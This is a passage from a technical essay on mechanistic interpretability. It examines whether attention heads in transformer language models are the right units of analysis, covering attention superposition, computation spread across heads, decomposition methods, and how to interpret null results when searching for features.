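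A one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions solved the task perfectly. Each head attended to only one of the signals present, the one that came first in a fixed order of priority. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, for the other. As a result, when two different signals were present, each head attended to a different one.

A head's order of preference also rules out some pairs. If the first head attends to 3, the text contains no 2, so the head can leave out the pair (2, 3). With 3 and 4 in the text, it attends to 3 and raises the logits of (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, and raises the logits of (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). Only (3, 4) is raised by both heads. If each head adds 5 to the logits it raises, the correct pair has a logit of 10 and four others have 5, which gives the correct pair a probability of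 about 0.97.

This is an elegant way to share work, but it is doubtful that it counts as superposition. One head with at least four dimensions can solve the same task by attending equally to both signals and raising every pair that contains the attended token. Both tokens then raise the correct pair. Pairs such as (3, 3) need a slightly larger weight so that the head can recognise a repeated signal. The trained models tended to learn the two-head scheme even when this simpler solution was available, so a lack of heads does not explain why they used two. Two heads of only one dimension each could also solve the task, and they would have a real shortage of space. One of the researchers later agreed that interference and distributed computation are not enough to establish superposition.

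### Gated attention blocks

In 2023 another group tried to undo the spreading in the skip-trigram models. They trained a replacement for the attention layer that had twice as many heads and a gate on each one. The gate depends on both positions:

gateᵢⱼ = gᵢ · g′ⱼ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here gᵢ and g′ⱼ are short learned projections of the residual stream at the two positions. The gate multiplies the attention weight, so a gated head can send nothing, whereas an ordinary head's attention weights must sum to one. A gated head whose gate opens only from token 1 to token 0 can safely write 6 whenever it reads 0.

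Training rewarded the block for reproducing the original layer's output and penalised it for opening several gates between the same two positions:

penalty = (Σₕ gₕ^0.6)^(1/0.6), with h running over the heads

One fully open gate has a penalty of 1, and two half-open gates have a penalty of about 1.59. The block therefore tends to use one head for each connection.

They tested this on a four-head model that had learned the five rules listed above. They counted a rule as belonging to a head if the model still ranked the right answer first no matter which of the other heads they removed. In the original model, four of the rules each belonged to a single head, but "0 … 4, then 9" depended on all four heads. In the gated block, which had eight heads, every rule belonged to a single head. The method also worked in the other toy models they tried.

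This does not show that the original model had five separate units in superposition. The researchers did not work out which algorithm the trained models used. If it was the conditional Anthropic described, the gated block replaced one general algorithm with a list of five rules that gives the same output. The penalty favours such a list whether or not the original layer contained one. The method also cannot separate features spread over several layers, and the researchers had not yet tried it on a language model.

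### Five attentional features in two heads

The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to feature superposition. It starts with five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern A_f and OV matrix W_f. The model has only two heads and learns a pair of numbers m_f for each feature, which determines how much of that feature's pattern and OV matrix goes into each head. Multiplying this out gives the layer's output before a final ReLU:

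output = Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) × (information read by W_g, moved according to A_f)

The terms with f = g represent the five features working correctly, provided each m_f has length 1. The other terms are interference, in which one feature's information moves along another feature's attention pattern. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs have a dot product of −0.81.

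In the trained model, the pairs of numbers formed a geometric arrangement much like those in feature superposition, but only when the OV matrices were sparse. The formula suggests that this is because sparsity makes most of the interference terms close to zero. This model is a better analogy for superposition than the skip-trigram models, because it has more features than heads and the features share both heads. But it was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them. The mixture could also have negative attention weights, which a real head's softmax cannot produce.

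### Evidence from real models

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in an 18-layer language model. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like comments at a lab meeting.

The main tool was the multi-token transcoder, which learns 100,000 features for one attention layer. An encoder detects each feature at earlier positions. A fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns then moves the feature's activation to later positions, where a decoder writes the result. Many of the features were easy to interpret. One attended to items that break a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

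To test for superposition, the researchers trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. For the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition.

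This is fairly good evidence that single heads are the wrong units, but it does not show that the layer has too few heads for its features. Suppose three induction heads in a layer do nearly the same thing and each writes a third of the result. Because of this redundancy, the restricted version would need three active features where the mixed version needs one, even without superposition. A mixture can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, which helps whenever a head has several roles.

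Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span layers. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, first separately and then together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They regard this as significant evidence that some attention representations span layers.

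However, the result has a simpler explanation. Both layers read from the same residual stream, where a feature written by an early component can persist through many later layers. If the value vectors of both layers contain such a feature, it appears twice across two separate SAEs but only once in a joint SAE, which alone would halve the total. The layers may therefore share information without computing anything together.

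#### What would count as an example

A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attentional features are spread over several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would count as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 break lines do not qualify, because each is interpretable by itself even though their joint behaviour is complex. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports a closer match in transformers trained on artificial data, where heads can look uninterpretable although their sum performs a precise computation.

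The two Anthropic publications are consistent, and Jermyn, Luger and Batson worked on both. The 2025 evidence is about averages over thousands of learned features, while the 2026 statement is about individual cases that researchers have traced and confirmed. Averages can be good evidence for a phenomenon before anyone has a clear example of it. But the 2025 experiments mainly support the claim that several heads contribute to the same feature. "Significant evidence" seems too strong for the further claim that they do so because there are more features than heads.

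It is also unclear how to count the features in a layer. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the transcoder's features by the mixture of heads they used. The group sizes followed a smooth curve with no natural dividing line, although the researchers had expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. An induction head could therefore count as one attentional feature or as hundreds, and whether a layer has more features than heads may depend on this choice.

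#### Features that several heads share

He et al. found similar spreading in Pythia-160M after training thousands of small heads to replace each attention layer. For each small head, they counted how many original heads were needed to account for more than 90% of its output. About half needed one original head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. They report in the main text that about 25% are spread over several heads, which matches these counts only if "several" means at least three.

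One of these units predicts "you" by induction, and its output comes almost equally from L5H0 and L5H7 in that model. Both are induction heads, so this split looks more like redundancy than superposition.

Heads can also combine their outputs while each has a clear role. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". If each kind of head adds 2 to the logit of every word it supports, "Italy" gains 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" gain 2 each. Neither kind of head reliably gives the answer alone, but we can still describe each kind separately.

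### Why polysemanticity is not enough

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that researchers too often conflate the two. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Superposition also requires that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions.

Polysemanticity can occur without superposition if the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a rotation recovers each feature without interference. Training can easily produce this arrangement, because a model can reach a low loss without aligning its features with neurons. Similarly, two heads could each write half of each of two features. Both heads would then be polysemantic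 and both features distributed, even though there are no more features than heads.

The post gives two other possibilities: a network may represent features non-linearly, for example by using different strengths along one direction for unrelated things, or it may memorise data in a dense code with no meaningful features. Its author has no clear demonstration of either in real models and thinks that superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity in neurons. There is less reason to assume that it does so in heads, since a head can have several roles without superposition.

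A method that finds a better set of axes can separate features that are only misaligned with the current ones. But no rotation can recover every feature when there are more features than dimensions, so a method that relies on rotation will miss some of them.

### Features hidden in weak activations

Superposition would cause the most trouble if every head looked interpretable. Luger and colleagues describe a feature that many heads write weakly, while each head's strong activations fit some other role. They are thinking of an earlier example in neurons, a feature for Hebrew text.

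Suppose each of the 12 heads in a layer has a clear main role and writes a vector of length 5 when performing it. On Hebrew text, each head also writes 0.3 along one shared direction. Each head's top examples will all come from its main role, so a researcher who reads them will find a good description and stop. But the 12 contributions along the shared direction add up to 3.6, which is strong enough for later layers to use.

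The hidden feature would also be hard to notice within any one head. If each head's other roles cause random variation of about 0.5 along the same direction, that variation would obscure a contribution of 0.3. Across 12 heads, the contributions add up to 3.6, while independent variation adds up to only about √12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.7, so the feature is easier to detect in the sum. Ablating one head would reduce the total only to 3.3.

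Dictionaries trained on a whole layer have a better chance of finding such a feature, but researchers can still miss it because of how they read the dictionaries. Each head's share would be about 8%, so the feature would probably not appear in any of the top-ten lists that the annotator of GPT-2 small read. To confirm it, researchers would have to remove the weak contributions from all 12 heads at once, leave the strong activations in place, and check whether the model gets worse at Hebrew.

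## Computations spread over several heads

Distributed computation is any computation that several heads carry out jointly, such as twelve heads each weakly writing the same feature. Superposition is one possible reason for it, but heads can also share a computation when a layer has more heads than it needs. The architecture makes this easy because later components receive the outputs of a layer's heads only as a sum. If one head wrote an extra vector and another head in the same layer wrote its negative, nothing downstream would change.

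### Three ways to share a computation

Several heads may do much the same thing. In GPT-2 small, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 all copy names, and L5H5 and L6H9 both perform induction. Some of this redundancy may come from how heads develop. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a simplified model of attention in which the heads first go through an unspecialised phase, then align one by one with the directions that matter for the task. They designed it to capture the observation that many heads in real models stay redundant. Redundancy does little to hinder the search for interpretable heads, because each copy has the same description. It mainly makes ablation results misleading, since self-repair can hide the loss of one copy.

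Heads may also divide a computation into parts that make sense separately. The classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit do this, as do the two heads in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, which attend to different signal tokens. A researcher who studies one head at a time will find every part but must still work out how the parts fit together.

The hard case is a computation whose parts make sense only when we add them up. Only this case defeats a search that goes head by head. Suppose two heads, A and B, both move information about two unrelated properties of the text. Head A passes on both properties unchanged, while head B passes on the first unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The total for the first property then depends on the sum of their attention weights, and the total for the second on the difference:

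| | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back | Start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Attention of head B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| First property (A + B) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |
| Second property (A − B) | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 | – |

The start marker's value vector is close to zero, so attention to it has no effect. Neither head's weights follow an obvious rule, but in both totals a token's influence halves with each step back. For the second property, the influence also changes sign at each step. There are as many heads as properties, so a shortage of heads does not explain this arrangement.

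### Heads trained on independent processes

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies this problem in transformers whose correct computation is known in advance. The training sequences combine several independent hidden processes, called factors. The model represents each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and must update its prediction for each one separately.

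The theory fixes only the total that the heads contribute to each factor's update, so each factor need not have its own heads. If A and B in the table handled only the first property, we could move 0.1 of attention at any step from A to B (adjusting the start marker to match) without affecting the result. In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one factor, and some contributed to several. Which of these happened depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data-generating process, which roughly describes how quickly the influence of past tokens fades.

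To recover the computation when individual attention patterns are illegible, the paper introduces effective subspace attention. This is a number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits carry into a given subspace. In the simplest case, where the OV circuit of head h just multiplies everything in the subspace by a constant gₕ, it would be

Eᵢⱼ = Σₕ gₕ aᵢⱼʰ, with h running over the heads in the layer

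Here aᵢⱼʰ is head h's attention from position i to position j. In the table, the constants are both 1 for the first property, and 1 and −1 for the second. Eᵢⱼ can be negative, unlike an attention weight.

This is good evidence that heads can look uninterpretable while together computing something precise, because the researchers could compare the total with a prediction from theory. It doesn't show how common such heads are in language models. The measure also requires knowing the relevant subspaces, and nobody has a list of them for GPT-2. SAE directions could serve as candidates, but any errors in the SAE would carry over to the result.

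### Low-rank sparse attention

If heads are the wrong units, another option is to train better ones. This is the aim of low-rank sparse attention, the method behind the small heads that He and colleagues trained to replace attention layers. Each of these units computes its attention weights aᵢⱼ from queries and keys as an ordinary head does, but it reads only one number from each position and writes along only one direction:

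vⱼ = w_v · xⱼ

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

output of the unit at position i = zᵢ w_o

At each position, only the units with the largest activations z contribute to the output. As with direct feature attribution, a researcher can see how much of an activation came from each position.

He et al. trained a replacement for every layer of two models to reproduce the original layer's output, using 800 million tokens per replacement.

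| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, replacement | 18 million | 512 million |

To save parameters, groups of 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama share one QK circuit. The researchers also tested whether the replacement could reuse the original heads' QK circuits. It left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained with those circuits frozen, and 11.3% when it learned its own from a random start. They conclude that the new circuits capture something the original ones do not. But the gap is small, so the replacement can achieve most of its fit with the original attention patterns.

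#### What the units do

In Pythia-160M, the method recovered units for most of the roles that earlier work had found in whole heads, including induction, moving names, copy suppression, succession and attention sinks. As a more general test of interpretability, GPT-4o described a unit from examples and then predicted its behaviour on other text. Across 24 comparisons with SAE features from the same layers, the units scored significantly higher in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. So the units seem about as easy to describe as SAE features, and they also have an attention pattern that shows where the information came from.

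Llama-3.1-8B, for example, divides arithmetic among several units. For the prompt "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other units identify 62 in the same way, by its last digit and two overlapping ranges (38 to 63 and 55 to 99). No single unit identifies either number, but each can be described briefly.

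#### One behaviour split into many units

The main objection to this design is that it splits a high-rank role such as induction into many units, as an SAE does. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list separate units for induction of "ve", last names and abbreviations, for induction after "and" or "with", and for induction in Italian. Three units in layer 6 are all labeled "abbreviations in parentheses". So thousands of active units in a layer are not evidence that it has thousands of roles.

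The splitting also affects the finding that about half the units draw on more than one original head. Suppose two induction heads do the same thing, and the method splits their shared behaviour into a hundred units. All hundred will count as spread over two heads, although only one behaviour is shared.

He and colleagues chose single directions because they expect features in the residual stream to be single directions. They acknowledge that a group of units with a shared QK circuit is almost the same as an original head with a sparsity constraint. They still treat the units separately because units in the same group often do related but distinct things, and in some groups the units have no clear connection. They also list shared QK circuits as a limitation because it is uncertain whether such units can be understood independently.

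Most of the units were inactive, even after the researchers searched for better training settings. The method handles one layer at a time, so it would miss a computation spread over several layers. The researchers also tried to find units that feed the queries or keys of later units, as previous-token heads do for induction heads, but their early attempts failed.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the model's own weights instead of training a replacement for its layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each.

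They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. This resembles SVD, but the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. To choose one, the researchers require that only a few subcomponents are needed at any position and that the others can be removed without changing the model's predictions. A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a factor between g and 1 and penalise any change in the predictions. The lower a subcomponent's importance, the more of it can therefore be removed. Further penalties keep the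 importances low and make nonzero values rare.

They choose some of the factors at random and others by searching for the most damaging combination. The search guards against overlooking subcomponents that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, so each could look unnecessary, but removing only one shows that the model depends on it.

The resulting decomposition splits 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them are ever important, and on average 205 are important at any one position. The model's loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only those with a nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was robust to short searches for damaging combinations of subcomponents, but not to longer ones. The KL divergence from the original predictions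 was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. The subcomponents therefore describe the model only approximately, and one that seems unimportant may still matter in some combinations.

#### An attention score as a sum over pairs

The model stores the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one matrix with 768 rows, 128 for each head. The write direction of a query subcomponent therefore has six slices, and the same is true of the keys. Let u_c and v_c be the write and read directions of query subcomponent c, and p_d and r_d those of key subcomponent d. With a superscript h for the slice that belongs to head h,

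W_Qʰ = Σ_c u_cʰ v_cᵀ,  W_Kʰ = Σ_d p_dʰ r_dᵀ

Multiplying these gives the head's QK circuit:

W_QKʰ = (W_Qʰ)ᵀ W_Kʰ = Σ_c Σ_d v_c (u_cʰ · p_dʰ) r_dᵀ

The score between positions i and j, before scaling, is then

sᵢⱼʰ = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · xᵢ) (u_cʰ · p_dʰ) (r_d · xⱼ)

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds at position i, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds at position j. Only the middle factor, which measures how well the two subcomponents match, differs between heads. If the responses are 3 and 2 and the match is 5 in one head and 1 in another, the pair adds 30 to the score in the first head and 6 in the second.

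Unlike GPT-2, this model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. The middle factor becomes u_cʰ · R p_dʰ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. A pair can therefore match well at short distances and badly at long ones. In layer 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, so each head has at most 720 pairs.

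#### Attention to recent tokens

The clearest case of a pair of subcomponents acting in several heads involves attention to the previous token. In this model, L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. In L1H1 and several other heads, the largest query subcomponent, q:316, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

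Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Attention to recent tokens also disappeared when only the pair's contribution was removed from the scores on individual prompts.

This shows that one query direction drives similar attention in several heads, but it is less clear that the heads carry out a single computation. The subcomponent q:316 was important at 96.7% of positions, so it is close to a constant part of the query, like the query bias that helps produce GPT-2's attention sink. Removing something so general would probably affect many heads. q:316 also contributes to a different behaviour. Together with k:119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, it draws attention to the boundaries of sentences and phrases, at distances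 that vary from head to head.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from at the attended positions and found them about as dissimilar as random subspaces, or slightly more so. This suggests that the heads may collect different information from the same recent tokens, though the researchers describe these effects as very weak. This looks more like heads doing separate parts of a task than like the table above, where neither head can be understood alone. A simple previous-token score would have found L1H1 without any decomposition.

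Another query subcomponent, q:308, responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", so the model can detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The pairing is too broad, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Nearly all of this happens in L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5.

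#### Does the method favour pieces that span heads?

Most query and key subcomponents had nonzero weights in every head, which first led Bushnaq and colleagues to suspect that computations were distributed across heads. They rightly call this "weak evidence", because a subcomponent covers all six heads by construction and training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Even if each computation took place in a single head, small weights would probably remain in the others.

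The method may also favor subcomponents that span heads, because its training penalties count subcomponents regardless of how many heads each one covers. Suppose two heads read the same direction at the same positions but use it for unrelated purposes. One subcomponent can cover both heads, because their write directions occupy different slices of the same vector. Two separate subcomponents would have the same effect but incur about twice the penalty. The method would therefore tend to merge them, and the result would look like one computation spread over two heads.

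The preference may not hold if the heads need the direction at different positions, because separate subcomponents would then each be important less often, and the penalties could favour keeping them apart. A subcomponent can also be concentrated in one or two heads, as q:308 is. To measure the bias, researchers would need a comparison, such as a second decomposition in which each subcomponent can cover only one head. If the second decomposition needed many more subcomponents for the same accuracy, that would be evidence of sharing between heads, although redundant heads could produce the same result. Researchers could also try the method on a model built from heads that are known to work independently.

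The ablation of q:316 is better evidence than the weights because it changed attention in several heads at once. But it cannot distinguish a shared computation from separate computations on a shared input. To do that, researchers would have to show that later layers use the heads' outputs together and that no single output is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues left the later effects of these behaviours to future work and did not call their results superposition.

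### Parameter decomposition in GPT-2 small

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) had already applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 small, but it revealed nothing specific about the model's attention heads. They decomposed the model on only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Three of these, in the first block of neurons, responded to the athletes' names, and suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. A decomposition based on so little text can introduce computations that the original model does not have, so they added training losses to prevent this. Attention was a particular problem because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position.

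Christensen and Smith's experiment with a toy model is more informative about heads. The model had two layers with one head each and learned induction on a vocabulary of 128 tokens. The method found a single subcomponent for each query and key matrix, but 11 for the value matrix of the second head. Christensen and Smith attribute the 11 subcomponents to the number of tokens the head has to tell apart. The objection to the small units above therefore also applies to rank-one subcomponents.

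The splitting seems more limited here. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, whatever the number. The method also allows researchers to group subcomponents into larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did so.

#### The indirect-object heads

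*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applies a different version of parameter decomposition to all 72 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small. It splits each matrix into 6,144 pieces, or 442,368 in total. The method ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream, much like an SAE feature, and the piece is active only when that feature is. It trains the pieces of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues train theirs to reproduce the whole model's predictions.

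Cao and colleagues then looked at heads in the indirect-object circuit. In the induction head L5H5, one query piece responds to names and one key piece to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. In L8H6, which reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name, two value pieces respond to names and pronouns, more strongly when these are repeated. An output piece of L5H5 and one of L3H0, the duplicate-token head, were among the strongest inputs to these value pieces. This matches the route that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from L8H6 also suppressed its attention to the repeated name.

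Some of the pieces are coarser than ideal. L5H5 has a piece for "token after a name" but none for "token after John". Several pieces that behave similarly are only partly understood.

Cao and colleagues also report that Goodfire's method does poorly on larger models. They showed a language model five examples, four where one piece was active and one where a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

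| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Goodfire's method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues, who developed a rival method, made this comparison on one matrix per model. Only the Qwen-3-8B matrix comes from an attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. In their version of the test, their subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder features once they ignored very small importances. Cao and colleagues also tried ignoring small importances, but the scores on the larger models stayed near chance.

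The results for GPT-2 small suggest that individual heads are still useful units in its best-studied circuit, since a few pieces within each head accounted for the attention pattern that earlier work had described. But Cao and colleagues looked for these pieces in heads whose roles Wang and colleagues had already identified, so their approach would not find a computation that makes sense only as a sum over heads whose individual roles nobody has been able to describe.

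## What a failed search does and does not establish

A researcher may read a head's top examples, decompose its weights and train an SAE on its output, and still find nothing that passes the tests for an interpretable feature. This result shows that the head has no such feature only if the methods detect interpretable features when they are present, the text contained the cases where the feature matters, the head is the right unit to search, and whoever wrote the descriptions had the right concept. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice.

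A method can miss a real feature. For example, the SAEs trained on indirect-object sentences lacked features for most of the subject names in L10H0's query, although those names affect the prediction. Anyone who relied on these SAEs would have concluded that the query contains almost nothing about the subject.

A search can miss a head's role because of the text it uses. A search limited to the indirect-object sentences would find no role for the induction head L5H1, because those sentences never contain the long match it depends on. Narrow text can also make a real effect look senseless. This happened with the heads that favoured the wrong name, whose behaviour McDougall and colleagues later explained as copy suppression by studying them on ordinary text.

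A single head is the wrong unit if its attention makes sense only when combined with the attention of other heads, which is why researchers proposed effective subspace attention. Redundancy is a different problem. When a head with a clear role is removed, self-repair can hide the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one changes little.

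A search can fail because its concept is too narrow, and this is the easiest failure to overlook. Someone who defines induction as copying the token that followed an earlier identical token will find no rule in the fuzzy induction heads, which the Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis describes as doing induction on features. In the indirect-object circuit, researchers knew for two years that a positional signal mattered before anyone thought to describe it in terms of the word "and".

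### How much a null should change our minds

How much a null tells us depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the head has an interpretable feature. Let S be the share of real features that the method detects, and F the share of heads without one where it reports one anyway. By Bayes' rule,

P(feature | null) = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

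Suppose 70% of heads have a feature (p = 0.7) and the method falsely reports one in 10% of the heads that don't (F = 10%). Among 1,000 heads, 700 have a feature and 300 do not. A method that detects 40% of real features misses 420 of the 700 and correctly finds nothing in 270 of the 300. The probability that a head has a feature when the method finds nothing is therefore still 420/690, or 0.61. A method that detects 95% misses only 35, and the probability falls to 35/305, or 0.11.

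| Real features detected | False positives | Probability after a null | Probability after a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The method in the last row reports a feature almost everywhere. It rarely misses one, but its null results are as weak as those of the 40% method, and its positive results are nearly uninformative too.

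Several weak null results can together be meaningful evidence against a feature. If two methods each detect 40% of real features and fail independently, two nulls lower the probability that the feature exists from 0.7 to 0.51, and five lower it to 0.24. But methods that rest on the same assumptions tend to miss the same features. He et al. compared the errors of their small attention units with those of SAEs trained on the same attention layers. Both methods tended to do badly on the same layers and tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. The researchers suggest there may be "dark matter" that no sparse dictionary method captures. A null from an SAE and a null from their units should therefore count as little more than one null.

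### How much text a search needs

Some roles are rare. If a head performs a role once in 100,000 tokens on average, and the occurrences are independent, the probability that a sample of 10,000 tokens contains none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

If an attention head performs some role only once every 100,000 tokens on average, a search of 10,000 tokens would miss that role about 90% of the time, however good the method. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300,000 tokens. One occurrence is rarely enough to suggest a rule for what the head does, and collecting 20 takes about 2 million tokens on average.

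Real occurrences also cluster, which makes a sample more likely to miss them. A role involving chess notation may occur ten times in one document and never in the next thousand. If it averages one occurrence per 100,000 tokens, such documents would turn up only once per million tokens, and a sample of 10,000 tokens would miss them about 99% of the time. Short extracts from many documents therefore cover more roles than a few long documents, although they miss any role that depends on distant context.

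Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences containing about 277,000 tokens. If a head's role occurs independently about once per 100,000 tokens, a sample of that size has about a 94% chance of including at least one instance. But the model read each sentence separately, so no number of sentences could have revealed a head that connects one sentence to another.

A researcher can also miss a role that is present in the sample. If the head attends more strongly when it performs a more common role, that role will fill the list of top examples. Kissane and colleagues warn that their ranking of features may mislead in this way. Researchers can reduce the risk by reading examples from every range of activation, as Kissane and colleagues did when judging individual features.

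### How many false finds to expect

Searching harder for features creates the opposite problem, because more tests produce more false finds. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for 20 properties, such as attention to dates or to opening brackets, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If no head responds to any of the properties, the 2,880 tests will produce 2,880 × 0.05 = 144 false finds on average, or one per head. If the tests are independent, about 64% of the heads will have at least one false find.

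*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "responses" to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper includes a similar demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Using the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, the analysis found directions in several layers that correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

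A correction for multiple tests would remove these finds. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/2,880, or about 0.000017. But a stricter threshold also makes a null result weaker evidence that an effect is absent. The ordinary threshold would detect a real effect three standard errors in size about 85% of the time, and the strict one only about 10% of the time. If a researcher corrects the threshold and then reports that 140 heads "showed no effect", that result mostly reflects the strict threshold.

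More data solves this, if it is available. With four times as much text, the same effect would be about six standard errors, and the strict test would detect it about 96% of the time. Researchers can also test fewer properties, or use one sample to choose candidates and a new one to test them.

### Controls that make a null informative

The values of S and F in the examples above are invented. Nobody has measured them for most searches, which is the main reason null results about attention heads are hard to interpret. Researchers can estimate both values by running controls.

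#### Known heads

A search can first be tested on heads whose roles other methods have already established. Kissane and colleagues did this informally when they inspected all 144 heads through SAE features. They recognised previous-token, duplicate-token, successor and induction heads, so the method can work, but how often it works is much less certain. For layers 5 and 6, they report identifying two of three known induction heads, although their list of notable heads includes three in these layers (L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9). With two successes in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 9% to 99%.

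Some known roles were easy to miss in this inspection. Several studies describe L0H1 as a duplicate-token head, but its top six features all responded to forms of "of". L10H7 is the best-tested head in the model, yet it is not among the six heads listed as notable in layer 10. The same researchers had traced a suppression feature to L10H7 by starting from the feature and looking for the head.

The researchers judged the rest of layers 5 and 6 to be "less interpretable through SAE features", a null result that is easy to overinterpret. It covers even L5H8 and L5H9, two induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. Their role may be minor on ordinary text, or the top ten features may not have included it. In either case, the result describes the combination of head and method, and the researchers word it that way.

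A search would have to succeed on 59 known heads out of 59 to establish a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. GPT-2 small may not have that many well-understood heads. The ones it has are also unrepresentative, since researchers discovered them first because they were easy to find. A method's success rate on known heads is therefore probably higher than on the others.

#### Planted features

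Artificial data avoids this bias because the researcher decides which features it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200. They trained four recent types of SAE on these vectors, gave each 3,200 features to learn, and set the number of active features to 20, the true average.

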